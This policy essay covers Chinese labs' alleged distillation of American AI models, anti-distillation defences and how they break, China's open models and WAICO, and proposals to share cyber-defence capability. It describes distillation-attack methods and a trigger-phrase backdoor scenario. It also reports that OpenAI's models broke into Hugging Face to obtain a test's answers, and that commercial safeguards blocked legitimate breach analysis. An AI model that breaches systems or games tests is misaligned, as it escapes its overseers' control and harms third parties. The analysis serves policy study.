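If Anthropic had let a Chinese bank use Mythos, the bank would have received only text, and Anthropic could have cut it off at any time. But if the bank had passed Mythos's answers to a Chinese AI company, the company could have trained its own model on them and kept using that model after the bank lost access. American labs and security agencies say Chinese companies have been training on the outputs of other American models on a huge scale. Beijing replies that the whole industry does it.

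### How distillation works

To distil a model, a company first writes many questions about the skill it wants, such as repairing software. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. The company never sees the teacher's weights and still needs its own chips.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria. A student trained on such grades can improve by trial and error, and may find solutions that the teacher never gave.

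### What the student learns

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much a student model's performance depends on training on a teacher model's step-by-step working as well as its final answers. A teacher with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 questions in mathematics, programming and general conversation. A student with 7 billion parameters, trained on the full answers, solved 67.8 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. A student trained on only the final answers solved 31.4 per cent. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

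The student was already a capable model before the experiment, so we can't tell from its high programming score how much it learned from the teacher. Part of its decline in mathematics may also have come from training it to answer without working anything out. Still, the experiment suggests that it is hard to share code without also sharing the skill of writing it, which complicates lending a rival a tool for repairing software.

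Safeguards are passed on less reliably than capabilities. A lab that wants Claude's programming skill has no reason to collect its refusals, so the model it trains may never learn to refuse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on defences against distillation, cites research showing that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training. DeepSeek seems to have been selective about which restrictions it wanted. According to Anthropic, it used Claude to write answers on politically sensitive subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors.

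Nobody outside the labs knows how capable distillation can make a student model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* says that some distilled models have matched or even beaten their teachers at a fraction of the cost. But the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, concedes that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals. Both claims may be right, since a student can equal its teacher on one kind of test and be worse at most other things. Distillation also requires an existing teacher model, so it is better for keeping a lab close behind the leader than for putting it ahead.

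### The accusations and the evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 (less than 1 per cent) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The labs allegedly got around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers by buying access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

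Anthropic's account is fairly detailed, but the company did not publish the records behind it. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models through "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). This supports part of Anthropic's account, though both companies compete with the labs they accuse. The three labs had not publicly replied when TechInformed covered Anthropic's report.

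The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Kratsios wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies. A day later the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments, as Dawn reported in *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

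On 8 September the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of requests, and lists the models and skills that several of them targeted.

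Some of the advisory's lists of distilled models are puzzling. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and turned it off for most of that month, so Moonshot would have had to work fast to release K3 in July. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that this is possible.

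The agencies also make a larger claim with less support, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale does show that the labs found distillation useful, but a lab can make millions of requests and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, said after the April memorandum that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The advisory does not settle the question, because it does not compare models trained with and without the American data.

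The advisory also claims, in both its summary and its section on attribution, that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it does not give a basis for this. Awareness is quite plausible, at least by 2026. Anthropic mentions an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and Washington reportedly sent Beijing a formal message on the subject in April. But a government can know about a practice without ordering or funding it, and the agencies do not claim that Beijing did either.

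### China's reply

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. The commerce ministry answered the September advisory within a day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* says the advisory contained no evidence. That is a fair criticism on whether the Chinese government knew about the distillation, but too strong for the advisory as a whole.

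The ministry argued mostly that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique and that American companies have distilled Chinese models extensively. It did not deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models. Anthropic agrees that the technique is neutral, since labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. University researchers have also trained small models on the outputs of commercial ones for years. The comparison with American use of Chinese models is weaker, because Chinese developers publish many of those models under licences that allow such use, so nobody needs a false account to use them.

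A better argument that American labs apply a double standard is that they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet, much of it without asking. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* raises this objection. A novelist whose books helped to train Claude may not feel much sympathy for Anthropic. That is a reason to treat the novelist better, but using false accounts is still dishonest.

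The ministry also said that the accusation had no basis in law. That claim has some force because the law is unsettled. Anthropic has asked for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Using false credentials to get around a ban looks easier to prosecute, but it would still be hard to prosecute someone who stays in China.

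*China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, in Global Times, carries a longer version of the statement, in which the ministry accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony" and criticised the terms that bar users by country. Closing fraudulent accounts stops a particular act and leaves Chinese labs free to develop their own methods, so it is not containment. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would go further and let the president freeze the property of companies that distil American models. A proposal in Just Security would escalate towards such sanctions but exempt AI safety talks from the first stage. Unlike the chip controls, it has a stopping point, because the sanctions would be relaxed if the labs verifiably stopped.

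The two policies are hard to separate, however. Anthropic says distillation undermines the chip controls by giving Chinese labs another way to close the gap. A Chinese official who regards the controls as containment will naturally think the same of a measure meant to make them work.

### Beijing protects its technology too

On 27 April, four days after the White House memorandum, China's main planning agency prohibited the American company Meta from buying Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta had agreed in December 2025 to pay $2 billion for Manus. The start-up began in China and later moved abroad, but China's commerce ministry still reviewed the deal under its rules on export controls and overseas investment, according to Tech Newsday's *China blocks Meta’s $2B AI acquisition, orders deal unwind* (2026).

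The agency's one-line statement gave no reason. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, say the deal had apparently raised concern in Beijing about the transfer of advanced technology. If so, Beijing was worried about a much fuller transfer than distillation. Meta would have got the company's code and the people who wrote it, whereas a distiller gets a model's answers and has to work out the rest. The sale was also open and voluntary, so China was claiming a right to stop a transfer the owner had agreed to.

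By July, Chinese officials were reportedly discussing wider limits. ChinaTechNews' *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) relays a Reuters report that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to the country's most advanced models. The officials also discussed using national security law against people who steal or leak AI technology. The report describes only discussions and relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Manus decision.

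Two months later the commerce ministry said that global AI resources should be openly and fairly accessible. Beijing could reconcile the two positions by keeping a few models secret and publishing the rest, but American companies could say much the same about their own products. The ministry would probably be less willing to call distillation neutral if an American company used false accounts to distill a Chinese lab's best closed model.

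### Can a country share a model without letting the rival copy it?

The risk depends on the form of access. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe access by how many requests the copier can make, how many different questions it has to ask, and what the interface lets it send and see. They tested a defence that subtly alters a model's answers to make them worse for training. In the original trials, it cut the accuracy of the student (the model trained on the answers) by about 40 per cent, but also cut the accuracy of the teacher (the model being copied) by 20 per cent. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training restored much of the student's lost accuracy.

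Hiding a model's reasoning does less damage to the product. OpenAI and Anthropic already show customers summaries instead of the original reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems, finds that the summaries still leak useful information. Summaries also make it harder for honest users to check answers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests rewriting the reasoning instead, by removing the model's remarks to itself and reordering its conclusions. This reduced a student model's score on a mathematics competition from 54 to 47, which would slow copying a little.

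| Form of access | What a copier can collect | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation with the working shown | Almost anything it thinks to ask for | Nothing |
| Open conversation with summaries | Answers, and hints of the method | Some ability to check the reasoning |
| A fixed number of questions | A small set of examples | Large jobs, such as checking a whole bank's software |
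| A set form of answer, such as a list of flaws and repairs | Examples of one skill | Explanations and follow-up questions |
| Results only, from a model that the giver's staff run | A few finished repairs | Control of the work, and the privacy of its own code |

Limiting the number of questions is a compromise that works badly for defence. Suppose a bank has 10 million lines of code and can submit 500 lines per question. One complete check takes 20,000 questions, twice as many as Jiang used to train a student model. A limit low enough to prevent distillation could therefore also prevent the check. Restricting the bank to questions about its own code would protect the model's other abilities, but the answers would still be good training data for finding flaws, the skill the giver most wants to protect.

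Sharing a model's results without letting the other side converse with it gives a rival the least to train on. If American engineers ran the model on the bank's code and handed over 40 repairs, a Chinese lab could learn something from them, but 40 examples are very few for training. This limited exposure is the main advantage of the supervised check that might have replaced access to Mythos, though the bank would have to call the engineers back whenever it changed its code.

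The American agencies' advice creates another problem for any shared model. They suggest watching for accounts that run day and night and quietly moving suspected distillers to weaker models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A bank that scanned its software overnight would look suspicious by that standard. It might then get a reassuring report from a model too weak to find the flaws, and never know. An open refusal would be much safer for the bank, so an agreement to share a defensive model would need to rule out secret changes to its answers. The bank could test this promise by planting known flaws and checking whether the model found them. That would expose a generally weaker model, but not one instructed to overlook a single important flaw.

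## China's open models and its proposed world AI organisation

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a bank, for example, can run a model on its own computers without worrying that the supplier will quietly replace it with a weaker one. The Chinese government presents this openness as part of a broader offer to share AI with the world, which also includes a new international organisation in Shanghai. This time China is offering capability, and Americans are suspicious of its motives.

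### An equal right to develop AI

In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which all countries would have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China expanded this into the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its own AI plan. China's plan includes removing technology barriers, building open-source communities across borders, and helping poorer countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. Countries would also share information about AI safety risks.

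The plan binds nobody, including China. Under it, technology should flow openly if it is "non-sensitive", a term the plan does not define. American officials could therefore exempt advanced chips by calling them sensitive, and Chinese officials could do the same with rare earths.

A year later Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a speech, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). He encouraged open source and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Guo Jiakun went a little further at the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press conference on 26 October 2026, saying that every country has a right to possess the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development".

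Such a right could mean that nobody may stop a country from building its own AI, or that countries with the necessary chips and models must supply them to others. The first version is easier to defend, and it gives China a fair complaint, because Washington claims authority over chips made in Taiwan as well as declining to sell its own goods. A right to be supplied would be awkward for Beijing, which restricts exports of rare earths and has reportedly discussed limiting access to its own best models. Neither version can be unlimited, since Xi also wants AI to stay under human control. The disagreement is therefore over who decides when a danger is serious enough to justify a restriction.

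### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and help keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are very general and do not include inspecting laboratories or licensing models.

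WAICO's 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None is a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. WAICO is outside the United Nations, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he describes the organisation as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

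When the foreign ministry held its regular press conference on 9 November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had just become the first to ratify the agreement. Guo said China was still working to get the organisation running. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

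That is roughly what American hawks fear. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that Beijing wants WAICO so that it can write the rules and speed the spread of technology to China and its allies. They compare this with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

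WAICO can hardly transfer American technology to China while the United States and its closest allies stay out. Technology could more plausibly pass from China to Iran or Russia. But people in both countries can already download Chinese models, so WAICO would make a big difference only if it supplied chips, computing power or engineers. Xi's announcements so far are modest. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

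China has also invited the United States to join the organisation. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made the offer in a newspaper article shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Beijing risked little by making the offer, because Trump was very unlikely to accept. At the summit he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says US opposes ‘any form of globalist regulation’ of AI* (2026).

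The United States has been building its own group. In November it and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, promised to protect AI technology that would give a hostile power a real military or intelligence advantage. Mao Ning, a Chinese spokeswoman, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). The American group's stated purpose is narrower than keeping the largest possible lead. Whether it amounts to containment will depend on how much technology its members decide to protect.

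### Publishing a model gives it to rivals too

China offers its training places to developing countries, but its published models are available to everyone, including American companies and the American armed forces. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Forkast reports that the model has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model fits in the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Most individuals could not afford such a server, but many companies or a successful criminal gang could.

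Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.2 back. It could delete the model from its own website, but not from anyone else's servers, and it does not know everyone who has a copy. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to turn off Fable 5 worldwide in June because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Z.ai found that GLM-5.2 could help with something dangerous, it could publish a safer version, but the people it was most worried about would keep the old one.

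The same permanence makes a published model easier for a distrustful country to accept, because the country has less reason to fear a hidden off switch. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it offline, whatever Z.ai or Beijing decides.

Publishing a model can also undermine another company's decision to withhold a similar one. If Barry's estimate of GLM-5.3 is right, Z.ai gave everyone, including American hospitals and Russian criminals, a model close to the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had withheld from China.

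### A Chinese model in an American company's defence

The United States put Zhipu on its list of restricted buyers in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's armed forces. The listing limits what Americans can send to the company but does not stop them from downloading its models, and eighteen months later an American company used one of them to investigate a break-in.

The company was Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and did not yet know who was behind the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, its staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, and they wanted AI to help.

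Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The log contained many real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the sender is investigating an attack or preparing one. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the model the team had tried came from a leading American company, which Hugging Face did not name.

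The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. With AI's help, the team finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The credentials in the log also stayed inside the company, as they would have with any model run in-house.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test. It later gave Hugging Face access to its cyber models through a programme for vetted defenders.

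| How a defender gets a model | Could Hugging Face use it for this work? | Could a Chinese bank? | Could a criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access to an American company's model | No, the safeguards blocked it | Not officially | Only by getting round the safeguards |
| Vetted access to an American company's model | Not until OpenAI added it afterwards | Very unlikely | Only by deceiving the company |
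| Published weights on its own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses the case to argue against judging models by their country of origin. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain deliberate flaws and that they undercut American competitors. But he says that if the United States had banned them for those reasons, Hugging Face could not have used the Chinese model that worked.

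That is a good argument for open models, but a weaker one for Chinese models in particular. American companies, including OpenAI, also publish weights, and Hugging Face does not report trying their models. It probably chose GLM-5.2 because the best open models were Chinese. Vetted access might also have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

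Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But nobody can publish a model for defenders alone. Still, GLM-5.2 was good enough to investigate this breach, though it was well behind the best American models. Working out what an intruder did may take less skill than finding unknown flaws, so a country could perhaps help a rival's defenders a good deal without giving them its strongest model.

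Z.ai is one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distilling American models. If they are right, some of the skill of Z.ai's model may have come from American models, and Hugging Face may have got from it some of the help that an American model had refused to give.

### Why Americans distrust the gift

Dodge and Hochberg think that Chinese labs train on American models and then publish the results in a way that hurts the leading American companies. They point to January 2025, when Nvidia's market value fell by about $589 billion in one day after DeepSeek released R1. The fall is evidence that investors were frightened, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Beijing planned it. A company that is behind has ordinary commercial reasons to give its model away. Doing so attracts users who would not have paid for the second-best product, and the company can later charge some of them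 for running it. Meta, for example, published its Llama models for years while it trailed OpenAI.

Releasing models openly is especially useful to Chinese companies because many foreign customers do not want to send their data to China, and they can use a downloaded model without doing so.

The suspicion about political influence is well founded, although China is not unusual in seeking it. DeepSeek trained its models to give answers that suit Chinese censors, and a foreign company that builds a product on one may pass those answers on to its customers. WAICO could add to this influence without any legal powers, because officials who train in China and run public services on Chinese models may adopt Chinese standards for convenience. The Trump administration's AI plan similarly supports open models "founded on American values", which it treats as strategically valuable because they might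 become a global standard.

Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to write sound code unless the prompt contains a particular phrase, and then to leave a weakness an attacker can use. Nobody can reliably find such a trick by inspecting the weights. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of political training than sabotage, but an American power company should be wary either way. The risk was smaller for Hugging Face, which needed the model to read a log rather than write software the company would depend on.

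The best-documented complaint about China's open models is their weak safeguards, for which the evidence comes from CAISI's tests of a DeepSeek model. Even good safeguards would give limited protection, because users can remove them from an open model with a little further training.

Chinese officials mostly answer these complaints with general principles. They describe AI as a public good, and Xi's remark about overstretching national security implies that Washington exaggerates the danger. In November the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, promised that China would keep encouraging open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *China willing to work with parties for fruitful APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2026). An American company can't judge from these statements whether a particular model is safe to use. Published test results would be a better answer, but most Chinese models are released without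 them.

### Can anyone control a model after publication?

Xi's insistence on human control of AI is hard to reconcile with publishing model weights, because the developer gives up control of the model on release. Whoever downloads the model may control it fully and still use it to commit crimes such as bank robbery.

Chinese regulators know about the problem. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance for developers and users. Its 2025 version already warned that flaws in a published model spread to whatever others build on it, and that criminals can adapt such a model more easily. Version 3.0's warning about deceptive models matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that discovers the deception after release cannot withdraw an open model. The 2025 Action Plan asks for safety guidelines for open-source communities, a system for testing risks,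 and stricter management of riskier AI.

A useful test of an open model before publication has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, so publication seemed unlikely to add much danger. Chinese labs could run the same kind of test and report only how the altered model compared with models already available, without telling the United States anything about their methods.

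That comparison has favoured Chinese labs because they are behind American ones. When an American lab reveals that a closed model has a dangerous new capability, defenders get about half a year to prepare before an open model has it too. If a Chinese lab took the lead and released its model openly straight away, defenders would get no warning. The case for openness is therefore strongest while China trails, which is awkward for the Chinese government because it hopes to catch up.

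### Asking China to close its models

American officials could respond by pressing China to stop publishing its strongest models. Beijing would almost certainly call this containment, with good reason if the demand covered every capable model. The demand would hurt Chinese companies most, because they would lose their main way of winning customers who do not trust Chinese servers. Countries that cannot get American models would also lose their best alternative. Because the United States already restricts China's access to chips, the demand would look like an attempt to block the one easy way for Chinese AI to spread.

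A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Both countries could agree to ban the publication of any model that, with its safeguards removed, would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The rule would address a specific danger, apply equally to American companies and leave nearly all existing models unaffected. It would still restrict China more, but no more than the danger required. For hacking, a delay might be enough, because developers can fix software flaws before a model's release, while nobody can remove the human body's weaknesses in the same way. A permanent ban on publishing models that are good at finding software flaws would also take away the kind of tool that helped Hugging Face.

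Beijing may decide to close some of China's strongest models without any American pressure, both to avoid losing technology and to keep hackers from using them against Chinese banks. American officials who now complain about Chinese openness would then have fewer dangerous models to worry about, but the next American company that needed an open Chinese model during a cyberattack would have to use an older one.

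## Proposals to share defensive capability with a rival

Publishing a model helps defenders in every country, but it also helps criminals. Some proposals would help Chinese defenders more selectively. They range from supervised checks of a few companies' software to a joint laboratory that would build frontier models for both governments.

### The case for sharing

The argument has four premises:

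1. Organisations in both countries run much of the same software, so a weakness in one country can hurt the other.
2. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries.
3. A country that feels defenceless has more reason to steal technology, strike first or race.
4. Copying a model costs almost nothing.

The conclusion is that the United States would make itself safer by giving China some defensive capability. All four premises are roughly true, but the conclusion follows only if the protection outweighs the harm China could do with the same capability. Each premise faces an objection on that point.

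Shared software is a reason for caution as well as for sharing, since a flaw that a Chinese bank finds in Linux could also let hackers into an American hospital. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers the best evidence so far that defenders can gain more than attackers. It compares 13 American organisations that had early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms that did not. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American group more than doubled the number of flaws it disclosed and repaired them as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, and the number exploited did not rise.

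The result of Mosk's study is encouraging, but the defenders had Mythos and most attackers presumably did not. Sharing the model with China would put it within reach of some of the world's best hackers, so we can't use the result to predict what would happen next.

Criminals are a more promising common enemy. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in a Track 2 dialogue. Contributor Kyle Chan imagines a hard-to-stop, AI-assisted attack on a bank that destabilises a country's financial system. He suggests that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including their prompts and apparent aims. Qi Haotian replies that preventing such attacks is not a concession to a rival.

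The objection is that China is one of the attackers. China Books Review cites China's espionage and its advance planting of cyberweapons as reasons for distrust. The government that regulates Chinese banks also directs hackers, and it could ask a bank for any useful tool the bank had received. This matters less for modest tools, because Chinese intelligence agencies probably have good ones already and would gain little from a model that a provincial bank would find very helpful.

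The third reason to share is to reduce the rival's fear. Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 has warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans can find the flaws in Chinese networks and China has no equivalent capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which a government that expected American AI to threaten its survival might attack to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Making China's banks safer might ease Zhou's concern, but it would do little to ease a government's fear for its survival.

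A country also loses bargaining power when it gives its rival what the rival wants. In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, Chris McGuire argues for blocking China's access to the most advanced technology. But this bargaining power is temporary. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, matched some of Mythos's results within weeks by combining older open-weight models. They searched the same code as Mythos, which may have made the job easier, and Mosk notes that GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench in June, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Even so, if China needed about seven months to catch up, Washington had only that long to trade access to Mythos for concessions.

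The fourth premise, that copying is nearly free, comes from *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). Running the copy still costs money, and IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* puts the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. The larger problem is that nobody can check a promise to share the best model. If Washington handed one over, Beijing could not tell whether a better one was running in a locked data centre, whereas Gorbachev knew that Reagan's missile shield did not exist yet.

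These objections apply much more strongly to proposals for sharing a powerful model than to proposals for sharing its findings.

### Differential access, and whether it stops at allies

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out a policy called differential access, under which developers share an AI system's cyber abilities in a way that favours defenders over attackers. A developer first judges how dangerous the model is, then how important each possible user is to everyone's security and how safely that user could handle the model. Weak tools can go to anybody, riskier ones to vetted users, and the most dangerous to a handful of users.

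Companies have since done some of what the policy proposed. According to Lawfare, the report suggested a small coalition of defenders such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which joined Project Glasswing about a year later. OpenAI now runs a programme with several levels of access for defenders.

Ordinary vetting does not work for customers in a rival state, however respectable they are. A large Chinese bank would rate highly on importance, and might rate highly on security if an American company looked only at its staff and computers. But the company could not vet the Chinese government, which can demand the results whatever the bank has promised.

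One scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* avoids this difficulty by having the owner of a very capable model keep it and use it to test other organisations' defences, a service the report calls "nation-state attack emulation". The customer learns where it is weak but never gets access to the model. A Chinese bank would have to invite Americans to practise breaking in, which its regulators would probably hate. The bank would also need to act on the results. IAPS points out that hospitals and utilities run all day and cannot stop to repair every flaw. If a bank in that position received 40 warnings and needed six months to deal with them, it would have to protect the list of unrepaired flaws during that time.

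The competing proposal is to share only among allies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) calls for a coalition that would work out what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and then prepare countermeasures. It compares this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle the dangerous pathogen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and puts agreements with adversaries in the last of five phases.

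The most dangerous work should clearly stay within a coalition of allies, because China is one of the states the coalition would be preparing against. But the coalition could not repair the code inside a Chinese power inverter in Germany. An alliance also reduces the problem of trust without removing it, since allies have their own reasons to worry about dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the supplier's side can revoke it, as Canadians discovered in June.

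### A pause for defenders to catch up

An essay in China Books Review proposes that when a new model passes a defined level of capability well above the existing best, its owner would observe a "defensive catch-up period". Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model overtook the American ones. The essay does not specify the capability level, the length of the period or which users would be permitted.

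If the two governments had set the mark at 50 on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview would have passed it in April 2026, and no other model that Mosk lists would have. Anthropic would have had to do roughly what it chose to do with Project Glasswing. The rule would have changed more for Chinese labs, because a lab that passed the mark could not have published its weights until the period ended.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the American lead is about seven months. A pause much longer than that would achieve little unless it bound both countries, because the other country would have its own model by then. Three or four months might be enough for the big software makers. By June, according to Mosk, the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025, and their repairs were keeping pace. But he could not observe whether customers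 had installed those repairs. A sensible rule would end the pause when most of the important users had updated, rather than on a fixed date.

Either government could easily cheat by letting its spies use the model during the pause, and the other would probably never find out. Still, a pause with some cheating is better than immediate publication, because spies would have the model either way and the pause would at least give defenders a head start.

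China Books Review would make deeper engagement depend on measurable changes in China's behaviour online, and does not see the pause as a first step towards generous sharing. It also doubts that a credible conversation about controlling AI is possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. If that is right, serious talks are least likely while the United States is furthest ahead and so has the most to offer.

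### Six ways to protect a bank

The Chinese bank from the earlier example has 100 serious flaws, 60 in software used worldwide and 40 in code it wrote itself. The table lists the options from least to most revealing.

| Option | What the bank gets | What the American side learns | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Fixes for the 60 shared flaws | Nothing about the bank | Washington could delay a fix for a flaw it uses |
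| Flaw notices | Warnings about Chinese products it has bought | How the maker responds | Either side could hold back its best finds |
| A scan by a third party | Fixes for most of the 40 flaws in its own code | How many flaws there were, if the operator is honest | The operator could leak, or the bank could submit someone else's code |
| Monitored use | The same, as often as it likes | Everything the bank asks and every answer | The bank could copy the model's skills, or the owner could weaken its answers |
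| Weights | A private model of its own | Nothing | The Chinese state could use the model for anything |
| Joint development | The model, and people who can build the next one | Chinese methods | Either side could run a better lab in secret |

Banks already receive repairs through ordinary software updates. But hackers on both sides can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not updated. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the time to deal with a flaw after disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. A bank that updates once a month would be exposed for most of that month.

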